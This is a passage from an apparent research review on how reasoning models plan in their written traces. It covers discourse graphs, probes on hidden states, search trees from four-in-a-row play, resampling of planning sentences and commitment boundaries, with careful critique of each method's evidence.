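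Lee and colleagues scored the model annotators on the hand-annotated traces with F1, which combines the share of proposed labels or edges that are right (precision) with the share of the human ones that the model found (recall). The best F1 was 0.865 for node labels and 0.646 for edges. If precision and recall were equal, about a third of the model's edges would be wrong and about a third of the human edges would be missing. The edge annotator that scored 0.646 failed repeatedly on 289 of the 1,260 traces, so Lee and colleagues used a weaker model for those, with an edge F1 of 0.583.

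When a person corrected the model's output on 30 traces instead of annotating them from scratch, the edge score was 0.869. That figure is probably too high, because a person shown a plausible edge may accept it even if they would not have added it themselves. Lee and colleagues also expect that annotating from scratch would give lower agreement.

Missing edges matter most for conclusions that depend on a path through the graph. If a model found 65% of the true edges, and its misses were independent, it would recover a path of three edges only 27% of the time. Someone using the graph to check whether an early plan led to the final answer could easily conclude, wrongly, that the reasoning model had abandoned the plan.

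This risk applies to one of Lee and colleagues' own findings. In reasoning models, 79.6% of the erroneous steps had no path to a final answer, which suggests that the models dropped most of their mistakes before answering. Lee and colleagues inspected 30 such steps and found that a missing edge explained only 10% of them. They also repeated the annotation with GPT-5.1 on DeepSeek-R1's competition mathematics traces. The share of errors with no path hardly changed (89.3% and 89.7%), but the share that led to a wrong answer fell from 7.0% to 1.1%. The main finding therefore seems fairly reliable, but the sizes of the smaller categories depend heavily on which model draws the edges.

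Individual labelling mistakes affect findings about overall proportions less. Lee and colleagues counted how often each combination of node, edge and node occurred, such as a Reasoning step with a *verify* edge to a Planning step, and compared models by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. The divergence was 0.083 between Qwen2.5-32B and DeepSeek-V3, which are not reasoning models, and 0.010 between QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning models built from them. The type of task affected the structure more than the choice of model did.

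The same annotators labelled every trace, so their habits could make different models look more alike. But those habits would not easily explain why the two original models looked so different. The similarity is probably real, though it is in the form of the reasoning and not the content of the plans, since two models can check their work equally often and still solve a problem by different methods.

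### Do the labels correspond to anything inside the model?

Lee and colleagues measured the influence of earlier steps on later ones with Thought Anchors, a method that blocks a model's attention to earlier steps. By this measure, the edges that readers see in the text are a poor guide to which steps influence which. The node labels have more support from hidden states.

In *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma4-31B solve mathematics and theorem-based problems, and kept the traces with correct answers. GPT-5 cut the traces into spans and labelled each with an operation, using a scheme based on George Pólya's stages of problem solving. The main analysis covers eight common operations. Only Decomposition, which means breaking a problem into smaller ones, belongs to the planning stage.

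The labels are approximate. When people labelled 84 of the spans, GPT-5 matched the majority choice on 64.

Jeong and colleagues compressed the hidden states from each span to seven numbers, choosing the compression that best separated the operations in the training data. Like Cox and colleagues, they then built each operation's probe from a difference of averages. They compared these probes with classifiers that used only the span's position in the trace, or only which words it contained. The table gives the AUROC on held-out spans, averaged over the eight operations, with hidden states averaged over each span.

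| Model | Position only | Words only | Hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.718 | 0.849 | 0.937 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.708 | 0.854 | 0.895 |
| Gemma4-31B | 0.751 | 0.802 | 0.899 |

The operations were easiest to separate in the middle layers. The result does not depend on training in long reasoning, since Qwen2.5-7B is a base model and the method also worked on Llama-3-8B.

For Decomposition alone, the AUROC was 0.980 in Qwen3-8B, 0.988 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.908 in Gemma4-31B. But Decomposition is the operation for which the hidden states add the least information beyond the text. The phrases that introduce it are so standard that the words-only classifier did slightly better than the hidden-state probe on AUPRC, a measure that combines precision and recall.

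Other controls suggest that the probe detects more than vocabulary. Jeong and colleagues compared each span with one that used similar words for a different operation and one that used different words for the same operation. For every Decomposition span they tested, the probe's score was closer to its score for the span with the same operation. Among Qwen3-8B spans that contained words typical of a competing operation, the AUROC for Decomposition was still 0.899. Some of those spans may also have contained Decomposition's own standard phrases, so wording could explain part of the result.

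Jeong and colleagues also tested where the signal comes from. When they prevented the first token of each span from attending to the 30 tokens before it, the hidden state matched its label less well on average. So the signal depends partly on what the model has just written. In a follow-up that tested the eight operations separately, the drop was statistically significant for five, but not for Decomposition.

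All of these probes read hidden states from inside the span, when the model is already writing the step. In the made-up trace, such a probe might recognise "First, the full total:" as a decomposition while the model writes it. To find a plan that the model represents before writing the step, a researcher would have to decode the step earlier, for instance at "Alternatively". Jeong and colleagues did not try this, and they did not test whether changing the hidden states along a probe's direction changes what the model does next.

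## Rebuilding a search tree from the written reasoning

When a reasoning model plays a board game, much of its trace consists of moves, so a researcher can rebuild the search tree as well as label the steps. The tree contains the moves the model considered, the replies it expected to each, its own answers to those replies, and so on. The researcher can then use the tree to test whether the model relies on its plan. If it does, it should pick the move that still looks best after the expected replies, even if another move looked better at first.

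Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) ran this test on the game four-in-a-row in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*. The models wrote out some lines of play several moves deep, but Chen and colleagues could predict the models' choices better by ignoring those lines.

### The game and the players

In four-in-a-row, two players take turns placing pieces on a board with 4 rows and 9 columns, and the first to get four in a line wins. Players can use any empty square, unlike in Connect Four, where pieces fall to the bottom.

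Four-in-a-row is probably much rarer in training data than chess and Go, the more familiar tests of planning. So much has been written about those two games that a model might remember a good move instead of working it out. Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues had also fitted a model of human search to people's play in four-in-a-row, in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (2023), and Chen and colleagues adapted that model for language models.

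Twenty-seven models played a tournament of 1,404 games, four between each pair. On each turn, the model received the board as a line of text and output the row and column of its move.

For 13 of the 27 models, including leading proprietary ones such as GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the provider does not show the full trace. Users get at most a summary, and a tree built from it would lack the intermediate steps that the summary leaves out. Chen and colleagues therefore analysed only the other 14, which include strong 2025 models such as DeepSeek-R1, Kimi-K2-Thinking and GPT-OSS-120B. These 14 models produced 9,696 complete traces in 1,092 games.

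### From text to tree

GPT-5 acted as the judge that turned each trace into a tree. Suppose a trace contains this made-up passage:

> I could play (2,4). Then they would answer at (1,3) or (2,2). Another idea is (0,3).

The judge would write the search tree as a nested list, [[(2,4), [(1,3)], [(2,2)]], [(0,3)]]. The model considered two first moves, expected two possible replies to one of them, and looked no further at the other. One move by one player is a ply, so the tree is two plies deep. Its breadth, the number of first moves considered, is also two.

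The judge could include only squares that the trace names, not vague phrases such as "near the center". It also had to separate moves under consideration from descriptions of the board. A simple program that collected every coordinate found 18.1 per trace, but a human annotator marked only 6.3 as moves under consideration.

One of the judge's rules counts threatened squares as separate replies. If a model writes that after (0,3) the opponent threatens columns 6, 7 and 8 of row 2, the judge adds all three squares as replies, though the model may have meant them as parts of a single line.

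To check the judge, the annotator drew trees by hand for 140 traces, ten from each model. Chen and colleagues compared the two sets with a measure from *ReJump* (2025), an earlier method for turning traces into trees:

similarity = 1 − (edits needed to turn one tree into the other) / (nodes in the larger tree).

The average similarity was 0.956, where two ten-node trees that differ by one edit would score 0.9. The judge got the maximum depth right in 98.6% of traces and the entire tree right in 75.0%. When a tree was wrong, it was typically off by a single node. Accuracy fell somewhat at greater depths.

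| Depth in plies | Share of the annotator's nodes that the judge found | Share of the judge's nodes that the annotator also had |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.3% | 97.7% |
| 2 | 93.0% | 92.5% |
| 3 | 89.5% | 95.1% |
| 4 | 83.7% | 83.7% |

The annotator's trees contained 800 nodes at depth 1, 186 at depth 2 and 164 beyond that. The average trace therefore contained nearly six first moves but only one or two replies, so most first moves had no reply.

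A nested list also loses the order in which the model visited the moves. *ReJump* keeps that order in a second layer, which records each return to an earlier node and whether the model went back to check it or to try something else.

### Four ways to score the moves

Predicting a choice from a tree requires a value for each position in it. Chen and colleagues used a heuristic, which is a quick estimate based on patterns already on the board:

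h(s) = w₀ · [centre(own) − centre(opp)] + Σ wᵢ · [C(own) · nᵢ(own) − C(opp) · nᵢ(opp)].

Here s is the position, "own" refers to the model's pieces and "opp" to the opponent's. The centre term weights pieces near the middle of the board more heavily. The counts nᵢ cover four patterns: two connected pieces, two unconnected pieces, three in a row and four in a row. A pattern counts only if it can still become four in a row. C multiplies the patterns of the player who moves next, and the other player's multiplier is 1. If C is above 1, a pattern is worth more to the player who is about to move.

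The heuristic stays the same in all four scoring rules, which differ in the positions they apply it to.

- The *full-tree* rule applies h at the end of every line and passes the values back up. Where the model is to move, the position takes the highest value among its continuations. Where the opponent is to move, it takes the lowest. This is the standard minimax procedure from game-playing programs.
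- The *myopic* rule sets V(s) = h(s) for the position straight after each first move, and ignores everything deeper.
- The *discounted* rule mixes the two. A position with continuations gets V(s) = (1 − γ) · h(s) + γ · V(next), where V(next) is the highest or lowest value among them, as in minimax. The discount parameter γ runs from 0, which gives the myopic rule, to 1, which gives the full tree.
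- The *no-tree* rule ignores the trace and applies h to every legal first move.

A softmax then converts the values into probabilities:

P(move i) = exp(Vᵢ) / Σ exp(Vⱼ).

The sum runs over the first moves in the tree for the first three rules and over all legal moves for the no-tree rule.

Suppose a model considers two first moves in its trace. Move A leads to a position with a heuristic value of 3, but the model writes down a reply that lowers the value to −2. Move B leads to a position worth 1, and the model writes no reply to it. The discounted value of A is (1 − γ) · 3 + γ · (−2) = 3 − 5γ, and the value of B stays at 1 under every rule.

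| Rule | Value of A | Value of B | Probability of A | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic (γ = 0) | 3 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Discounted, γ = 0.2 | 2 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Discounted, γ = 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Discounted, γ = 0.6 | 0 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Full tree (γ = 1) | −2 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

The myopic rule favours A, the full tree favours B, and the discounted rule switches between them at γ = 0.4. If the board also has a legal move worth 2 that the trace never mentions, the no-tree rule assigns a probability of 0.67 to A, 0.09 to B and 0.24 to the unmentioned move.

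Chen and colleagues fitted the weights, C and γ to make each model's actual moves as probable as possible. They compared the rules by negative log-likelihood, the average of −ln P over the moves played, where lower is better. If the model in the example plays A, −ln P for that move is 0.13 under the myopic rule and 3.05 under the full tree.

### What the choices followed

The models' trees were shallow, with a maximum depth that averaged 1.78 plies and ranged from 1.00 to 3.48 across models. Van Opheusden and colleagues had inferred depths of 4 to 6 for people.

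Models that built larger trees won more games. When Chen and colleagues predicted win rate from breadth and depth together, the coefficient for breadth was 0.075 (p = 0.0025) and the coefficient for depth was −0.015 (p = 0.82). This is reasonable evidence that models that consider more first moves tend to play better. It is much weaker evidence that depth doesn't matter, because there were only 14 models and those that searched more broadly also tended to search more deeply.

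GPT-OSS-120B played at two reasoning-effort settings. It built larger trees and won more often at the higher setting, and Chen and colleagues present this as causal evidence for search. But the higher setting may also have changed other things, such as how carefully the model read the board, so the result is better evidence that longer reasoning helps than that larger trees do.

The comparison of scoring rules covers 13 models, since Llama-3.3-70B produced too few usable trees. The myopic rule had a lower negative log-likelihood and a higher accuracy than the full-tree rule for all 13. The myopic rule alone predicted the right move on 1,236 turns, and the full-tree rule alone did so on 512. The fitted γ was close to zero for every model. All three rules that used the tree beat the no-tree rule, so the list of candidates helped predict the move, especially for models that considered only a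 few candidates.

To test whether the fitting procedure favoured the myopic rule, Chen and colleagues generated artificial choices from each rule, using the real trees, and checked which rule fitted them best. For 12 of the 13 models, the procedure identified the correct rule whichever one had generated the choices. It failed only for the model with the least data.

Chen and colleagues also replaced the heuristic, whose patterns came from research on people, with a more neutral one. It counted every possible mix of own and opposing pieces in each line of four squares and learned a weight for each mix. The myopic rule still had the lower negative log-likelihood for all 13 models, and γ was zero for ten of them. For the other three it was 0.21, 0.23 and, for GPT-OSS-120B at medium effort, 0.44. Chen and colleagues call these values small, but a γ of 0.44 is enough to change the choice from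 A to B in the worked example, so deeper lines of play may have mattered substantially to at least one model's choices.

### Cutting paragraphs out of the trace

A good fit shows only that choices and trees are correlated, so Chen and colleagues edited the traces of three models and checked whether the moves changed.

Claude Opus 4.7 labelled each paragraph by its role, the first move it belonged to, and the depth of every move it simulated. The researchers deleted selected paragraphs, gave the shortened trace back to the model as its own finished reasoning, and had it answer immediately in at most 64 tokens. They always deleted the paragraphs that announced the final decision so that the model couldn't simply copy it.

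For each of the three models, the table gives the share of turns on which the move changed. The control was to make the same cuts to the largest branch the model had *not* chosen.

| Text deleted | Chosen move's branch | Largest other branch |
|---|---|---|
| Final decision and the whole branch | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% | 1.2%, 0.0%, 0.4% |
| Same, but with depth-1 paragraphs restored | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% | 2.1%, 0.0%, 1.7% |
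| Same, but with depth-1 and depth-2 paragraphs restored | 3.7%, 2.1%, 2.4% | 1.7%, 0.0%, 1.7% |

Deleting only the final decision changed between 0.0% and 2.1% of moves, so the text about the chosen move clearly matters. The paragraphs that mention only first moves account for nearly all of its effect. Chen and colleagues conclude that the shallowest evaluation of each candidate drives the choice.

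The experiment better supports a narrower conclusion, that the model hardly needs the deep paragraphs to give the same answer once it has the shallow ones. A model might spend four paragraphs on replies and counter-replies and then write "So (1,4) looks strong". Because that sentence mentions only a first move, it would count as a depth-1 paragraph and be restored with the other shallow ones, even if the model reached it by looking ahead. A fairer test would delete the deep paragraphs and have the model regenerate everything after them.

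The last row of the table adds little, because it restores only paragraphs in which every simulated move is an opponent's reply. A sentence such as "If I play (1,4), they block at (1,5)" contains moves at two depths, so its paragraph is excluded in both conditions.

Restoring the depth-1 paragraphs also restores the name of the move, which can have a large effect on its own. Parfenova (2026), in *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?*, had GPT-4.1-mini choose moves in chess endgames and explain them briefly. Llama-3.3-70B then tried to guess the chosen move. It succeeded 4.7% of the time from the board alone, 68.0% with the explanation, and 7.3% when Parfenova removed the moves from the explanation. Apart from naming the move, the explanations contained little that pointed to it. They were short explanations rather than long traces, but the result makes it harder to attribute the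 effect of restoring the depth-1 paragraphs to an *evaluation* in them rather than to the move's name.

The three models still played their original move on 40% to 68% of turns after every paragraph about it was removed from their reasoning. They may have found it again from the opening paragraphs, where they describe the board and look for threats, or directly from the position.

### How short-sighted the myopic rule is

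The myopic rule ignores the deeper nodes of the tree, but its heuristic already includes some lookahead. If the opponent has an open three in a row after the model's move, the opponent can win on the next turn. The heuristic accounts for this threat by counting the pattern, without simulating the winning move. The neutral heuristic does too, through a separate weight for lines with three opposing pieces and none of the model's own.

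Under the myopic rule, the opponent always moves next in the positions being scored, so the fitted value of C measures how heavily a model weighs the opponent's threats relative to its own. Models with a higher C won more games, which suggests that the better players did attend to what the opponent could do next. "Myopic" here means only that the written replies added nothing to what the patterns on the board already revealed.

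The full-tree rule may also be at a disadvantage because it compares moves that have a written reply with moves that don't. In the worked example, A drops to −2 because the model wrote down a reply, while B keeps its value of 1 only because the model never considered one. Such comparisons are constant, since an average trace has nearly six first moves and only one or two replies. A reply adds an opposing piece and often blocks a line, so it tends to lower the value of the moves the model examined most closely, which are usually the ones it is inclined to make. A model could consider a block, judge that it would still be ahead, and choose the move on that basis, yet fit the myopic rule better. The multiplier C can correct some of this imbalance, because it depends on whose turn it is. The test with artificial choices doesn't rule out the problem, since it only shows that the procedure can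 tell these two rules apart.

Mistakes by the judge are a smaller worry, because it added and missed deep nodes about equally often and most trees had no errors, although a single invented reply can make minimax undervalue a good move. But no judge can recover moves that the model considered without writing them down. Xu and colleagues looked for upcoming steps in hidden states rather than in the text and also found a short planning horizon, though on different tasks.

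### The comparison with people

Van Opheusden and colleagues estimated the human depth of 4 to 6 plies from people's moves, not from anything people said or wrote. They fitted a search program to the moves and measured the length of the best line in the program's tree. The program also predicted response times and eye movements, which is good evidence that it resembled human play. But they note that their depths contradict what participants told them and exceed earlier estimates. The program often kept searching after its decision had settled. When they added a rule for stopping early, the estimated depth fell, although it still increased with experience.

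A trace is closer to a person thinking aloud than to a fitted search program. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this difference in method. The gap between 1.78 and 4 to 6 could shrink a lot if people had to write down the lines they considered.

The human players had also practised. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, a study of how people approach unfamiliar games, uses the same data for its model of an expert player, which searches to a depth of about 5. Its model of a newcomer searches quickly and not very far ahead. Chen and colleagues also make this comparison, likening the reasoning models' choices to those of human novices.

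They also say human expertise comes mainly from deeper search. The original data support this less clearly, because noticing what is on the board contributed at least as much to participants' improvement as looking further ahead. Over five sessions, participants gained 90 points on the Elo scale, a standard rating of playing strength. Van Opheusden and colleagues attribute 36 ± 11 of those points to deeper planning and 46 ± 12 to fewer lapses of attention.

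### Why deeper lines might go unused

Chen and colleagues suggest that transformers may be poor at passing values back up a tree scattered over a long text. The model has to recall which reply belonged to which move, perhaps from a thousand tokens earlier. Kang, Teh and Lee (2026), in *LinTree*, also treat traces as search trees flattened into text. They found that models that saw the whole history of a search did not reliably outperform a conventional search guided by a heuristic. Explicitly marking which earlier step each new step continued helped, which fits the idea that models lose track of the tree's structure.

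Another suggestion is that ignoring deeper lines may be the better policy for a model that often misreads the board, since its account of a position four moves ahead is likely to contain mistakes. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) gives two examples from a model trained by reinforcement learning on tic-tac-toe. On a board with six empty squares, the model wrote that only one was empty, and then played an optimal move. On another, it wrote out a conditional plan "to force a win", although both of its legal moves lose to correct play. The move it chose counts as optimal only because the other is equally bad. Two examples can't establish how common this is, but they show written lookahead that could not have been a sound basis for the move.

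### Other games and newer models

These results cover only one small game, four-in-a-row, and 14 models from 2025 or earlier. Models may rely more on deep lines of play in games where patterns are a poor guide to good moves, or after training that rewards them for using those lines.

The closest later study is *TsuGO* (Bai, Ma and colleagues, 2026), which built search trees from traces on life-and-death problems in Go. In these problems, the player must find the move that saves or kills a group of stones. *TsuGO* tested newer models, including Kimi-K2.5 and Gemini-3.1-Pro, on 600 problems. Two experts checked a sample of the trees and agreed with the extraction in 93% to 98% of cases, depending on the property.

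These trees look deeper than those in four-in-a-row, but each line ends in an extra node for the verdict, such as "Black lives". Excluding that node, Kimi-K2.5's deepest line averaged 3.6 moves on easy problems and 4.0 on hard ones when it had four options to choose from. The model therefore looked ahead nearly the same distance on both, although the standard solutions grew from 2.8 moves to 11.9. Its accuracy was 52.0% on the easy problems and 34.0% on the hard ones, compared with about 25% for random guessing.

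Bai and colleagues conclude that the width and depth of a tree matter less than whether the model spends its effort on the correct first move. Their score for search efficiency correlates strongly with accuracy (0.91). This is unsurprising, because the score is higher when a model explores the correct move early and at length, and models tend to explore the moves they end up choosing. The study adds evidence that the models' lines are short, but it can't confirm that models ignore their deeper lines, because it has no counterpart to the scoring rules or the deleted paragraphs.

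Bai and colleagues handled hidden traces differently from Chen and colleagues. They built trees from the summaries that Google provides for its Gemini models, but marked the results and left them out of the rankings. On easy problems without answer options, Gemini-3.1-Pro was right 65.0% of the time and its trees averaged 9.6 nodes, while Kimi-K2.5 was right 27.8% of the time and its trees averaged 24.7 nodes. Gemini may have searched more selectively, or the summaries may have left out most of the branches.

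## Testing whether a written step changes what follows

A planning step may determine how the rest of a trace goes, or the model might have continued the same way without it. Labels and search trees can't distinguish these cases because they describe only the one trace the model wrote. Researchers therefore have the model write other versions from the same point and compare what follows.

### Resampling a planning sentence

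In the made-up problem about adding the numbers from 1 to 20 that are not multiples of 3, suppose the model has just written "I'll subtract the multiples of 3 from the full total." A researcher keeps the trace through this sentence and has the model write the rest 100 times. She then removes the sentence and has the model write a new one in its place, along with everything after it. Generating the rest of a trace many times from one point is called resampling.

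Some of the new sentences will state the same plan in other words. She discards those runs and continues until she has 100 in which the new sentence means something different, such as "I'll add the numbers one at a time."

If 70 of 100 runs with the original sentence reach the right answer, and 40 of 100 runs without it do, the sentence raises accuracy by 30 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval is about 17 to 43 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. With this many runs, an effect of 5 points would be hard to distinguish from chance. The estimate depends heavily on discarding the paraphrases. If half of the replacements restated the plan, and those runs were also right 70% of the time, including them would raise the accuracy "without" the plan from 40% to 55% and halve the apparent effect.

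Accuracy can miss a sentence that only changes which wrong answer the model gives. A more general measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two sets of answers,

D = Σ p_without(a) · ln[p_without(a) / p_with(a)],

where the sum runs over every answer a. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical. If all wrong answers count as one, the example gives 0.4 · ln(0.4/0.7) + 0.6 · ln(0.6/0.3) ≈ 0.19.

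The comparison resembles a randomised experiment. Both sets of runs start from the same text, and only random sampling determines which sentence comes next, so nothing earlier in the trace can explain the difference between them. The replacements are also sentences the model would write on its own, whereas the paragraph cuts in the four-in-a-row study left traces that no model had written.

A written plan for adding numbers would have no effect on accuracy if adding them one at a time worked just as well, even if the model followed the plan exactly. To detect the plan's influence in that case, researchers have to compare the later steps as well as the answers. Even a large effect shows only that the written sentence matters, because the model may have had no plan until it wrote one.

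### Thought anchors

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) introduced this test in *Thought Anchors*, their name for sentences with an outsized influence on the rest of a trace. They took one correct and one incorrect trace from the reasoning model R1-Distill-Qwen-14B for each of ten mathematics problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. The 20 traces averaged 144 sentences, and GPT-4o labelled each sentence by its function. A replacement sentence counted as different in meaning if a separate language model scored its similarity to the original below the median for all pairs of sentences in the data.

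The runs that keep one sentence can be reused as the runs that replace the next. Even with this reuse, resampling every sentence of an average trace takes about 14,400 continuations, which is one reason the study is small.

Earlier researchers used a test that takes less compute. They interrupted the model after each sentence, forced it to answer immediately, and measured how much the sentence had changed the answer. Bogdan and colleagues found that calculations had the largest effect in this test. When they resampled instead, plans and expressions of uncertainty (a category that includes backtracking) had the largest effects, and calculations had less influence.

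The made-up problem shows how both results can be right. Just after stating the plan to subtract, the model has not calculated either sum, so a forced answer will probably be wrong and the plan will appear to have contributed nothing. After the calculations, a forced answer will probably be right. But once the model has chosen to subtract, it will do those calculations in nearly every run, and if a researcher removes one, the model does it again.

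Bogdan and colleagues describe a model working out how many binary digits are needed for the base-16 number 66666. It first reasoned that each of the five digits takes four binary digits, which gives 20. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three. Over sentences 6 to 12, the share of resampled runs that ended in the correct answer fell steadily. In sentence 13, the model decided to convert the number to decimal first, and the share rose sharply. It reached the decimal value, 419,430, about 20 sentences later and only then worked out that the answer was 19. Forced answers did not reveal the importance of sentence 13, because the model had announced a better method but not yet carried it out.

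A single sentence can change the outcome most on problems that the model solves about half the time. On a problem that it nearly always solves, most replacement plans would also succeed, so no sentence would stand out. The evidence that plans affect the outcome more than calculations do is therefore stronger than the evidence for the size of the difference.

### Evidence from attention

Bogdan and colleagues also looked for thought anchors inside the model. Each attention layer has several heads, and each head separately determines how much information a token takes from every earlier token. For each head, they averaged the attention that a sentence received from sentences at least four places later. Most heads spread this attention widely, but some, which they call receiver heads, concentrated it on a few sentences.

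Attention heads that concentrated on particular sentences in one half of the problems tended to do so in the other half too (r = 0.67). The 16 most concentrated heads also attended to similar sentences, with an average correlation of 0.60 between pairs of heads, compared with 0.45 for heads chosen at random. They attended most to plans, expressions of uncertainty and self-checks, and very little to calculations. Disabling receiver heads, the heads with concentrated attention, reduced accuracy more than disabling random heads did.

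This fits the resampling results, but across sentences, attention from receiver heads correlated only weakly (0.22) with the effect on later text. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that a sentence's position in the trace confounds this analysis, so part of the pattern may reflect where plans tend to occur.

Their remaining method, attention suppression, intervenes on the model by preventing every head in every layer from attending to one sentence. They then measured how much the probabilities of the tokens in each later sentence changed. Resampling captures a sentence's total effect, including its effect through the sentences in between, while suppression is meant to isolate the direct effect of one sentence on another. In the base-16 trace, suppression linked the decision to recheck the first answer (sentence 12) with the point where the model flagged the discrepancy between 19 and 20 (sentence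 43) and with its explanation of the mistake (sentence 66).

The results of suppression and resampling were positively correlated in 19 of the 20 traces, but the average correlation was 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five places apart. Some disagreement is expected because the methods measure different things. Suppression also prevents the model from attending to a sentence in its context, which never happens in training, so some of the changes may be side effects.

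Low scores are hard to interpret under any of these methods because an outcome can be overdetermined, meaning it has more than one sufficient cause. If a model states its plan twice, removing either statement alone may change nothing, so both will look unimportant. Bogdan and colleagues say that their analyses do not yet fully deal with this.

### Causal links and the links a reader sees

If attention suppression finds the steps that a model relies on, its results should resemble the links in a discourse graph. Lee and colleagues checked this on QwQ-32B's traces for competition mathematics problems. They scored pairs of steps by attention suppression and tested whether high scores predicted the links in their graphs.

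The scores did better than random guessing, but not significantly better than a rule that ignores the content and links each step to the nearest earlier ones. In the made-up trace, a reader would link "210 − 63 = 147" to the step that gives the full total of 210, three steps earlier. A score that mostly tracks distance would rank the two steps in between higher.

One explanation is that the model's computation doesn't follow the argument it writes. It might get 210 from a later sentence that repeats it, or compute it again. Another is that attention suppression measures reliance badly, especially over long distances. Its weak agreement with resampling also suggests this. Mistakes in the automatically drawn edges will have lowered the scores too, though the same mistakes affected the nearest-step rule.

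Lee and colleagues interpret the result as a gap between the text and the model's internal dependencies. It is a good reason not to read a discourse graph as a map of the computation, and an equally good reason not to rely on attention suppression alone. Nobody has yet shown whether resampling would agree better with what readers see.

### Steps that a trace can do without

A researcher can also delete a step and keep everything after it. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues, 2026) defines a step as important if the model can no longer reach the right answer without it. Resampling measures a different property, and a plan can easily have one property without the other.

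| Test | The plan to subtract the multiples of 3 | The calculation 3 × 21 = 63 |
|---|---|---|
| Force an answer straight afterwards | Little change, as neither sum is known yet | Large change, as only a subtraction is left |
| Resample from this point | Large change, if other plans work less well | Little change, as the model will redo the calculation |
| Delete it and keep the rest | Little change, as both sums are still in the text | Large change, if 63 appears nowhere else |

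Nikankin and colleagues studied five reasoning models on two sets of mathematics problems. They kept only problems that a model usually failed without reasoning, removed sentences that gave away the answer by themselves, and cut each trace at the point where it was enough to produce the answer. They then tried deleting the remaining steps one at a time, accepting a deletion only if the model still answered correctly in at least four of five attempts and the shortened text remained fairly probable under the model.

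The order of deletion affects how many steps are left. With an order based on gradients, which estimate how strongly each step influences later ones inside the model, 18% to 31% of the steps remained. When Gemini 2.5 Pro read the text and ranked the steps, 31% to 43% remained, which was more than with a random order in all ten combinations of model and dataset. The gradient-based order left fewer steps than the random one in nine of the ten, but only by 1.7 to 4.0 percentage points. Since a random order did nearly as well, many different small sets of steps would probably support the same answer.

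For their main result, Nikankin and colleagues trained a probe, a small nonlinear network, to predict from a step's hidden states whether the step was important or removable. The probe was right at least 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Gemini 2.5 Pro, judging from the text, was right at most 60% of the time, even when given all the preceding reasoning. Hidden states depend only on the text so far, so the information about a step's importance is present before the model writes the later steps that use its result.

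This could be a trace of planning, if the model represents which results it will need. But the gap between the probe and the judge, Gemini, exaggerates how much information the text lacks, because the probe learned from thousands of labelled steps while Gemini had no training on the task. Classifiers trained on the text did better than Gemini, though still worse than the probe. The model also computes its hidden states from the text, so the information must be there in some form, even if it is hard for a reader to extract.

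The labels also make the task easier because they leave out the steps in the middle, which the gradient-based procedure first kept and later deleted. The labels came from that procedure, so Nikankin and colleagues repeated the test with other labels to check that the result was not circular.

Probes on one model's hidden states could also predict which steps were important in a different model's traces. Another model should not have access to a model's private plan for the rest of its own trace, so it seems more likely that all these models represent whether a step gives the kind of result a solution will need. Accuracy fell by 10 to 20 percentage points when the model processed each step in isolation, so the signal depends partly on the preceding reasoning.

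### When further reasoning stops changing the answer

Many traces continue long after the model could have answered. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut traces after every sentence, forced an answer each time and recorded the model's confidence in it. They define the commitment boundary as the sentence with the largest rise in confidence,

i* = the i that maximises pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁,

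where pᵢ is the confidence after i sentences. If the confidence after successive sentences is 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.92 and 0.95, the boundary is the fourth sentence.

The rise is usually abrupt. In traces from gpt-oss-20b, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the size of the next largest. The boundary came 13% to 23% of the way through the trace for a Gemma 4 model, depending on the dataset, and 43% to 68% through for gpt-oss-20b. After it, the models often kept hedging and rechecking, but the forced answer hardly changed. Scalena and colleagues call this later text epiphenomenal, meaning it accompanies the process without affecting the result.

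The reasoning before the boundary was often a real search. In many traces, gpt-oss-20b was confident in one or more other answers before it reached its final one. These traces were more than twice as long as those that went straight to the final answer. Different traces for the same problem mostly passed through the same interim answers.

Scalena and colleagues then altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on competition problems to see whether the text before or after the boundary mattered more. They tested the earlier text by discarding everything after the boundary and altering numbers before it, and tested the later text by keeping the whole trace and altering numbers only after the boundary.

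| Share of numbers altered | Answer unchanged, earlier text altered | Answer unchanged, later text altered |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The comparison is somewhat biased toward the hypothesis, because the model still had an intact derivation to use when the later text was wrong, but had no later text in which to correct a mistake in the earlier text. Altering half of the later numbers changed 28% of the answers, so the model does use that text. It is more accurate to say that the later text seldom changes the answer when the model writes it normally.

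Scalena and colleagues trained a probe to read from a model's hidden states, while the model is still writing, whether it has no answer yet, an interim answer or its final answer. On held-out mathematics problems, stopping as soon as the probe detected a final answer saved 39% of the tokens and kept 89% of the original accuracy. Waiting for five such detections in a row saved 26% of the tokens and kept 98% of the accuracy. The lost accuracy means that some of the text after the stopping point was still useful, partly because the probe sometimes detected a final answer too early.

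The boundary is a poor guide to when a plan took effect. It depends on forced answers, so it marks the point where the model has the answer, which may come long after the step that led there. In the base-16 problem, forced answers would presumably put the boundary near the sentence where the model worked out 19, although the change of method in sentence 13 had already made that answer much more likely.

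The effect of a check may also depend on when it happens. In Lee and colleagues' graphs, reasoning models made an average of 19.1 checks per trace on a recent step in the middle of their work, and 6.1 on a finished answer. When a check in the middle led to an explicit correction, 20% of the corrected steps had a path to a correct final answer, compared with 5% of the original steps. These paths are links in the text, not measured effects, but they suggest that doubts expressed before a model finishes its answer can affect that answer.

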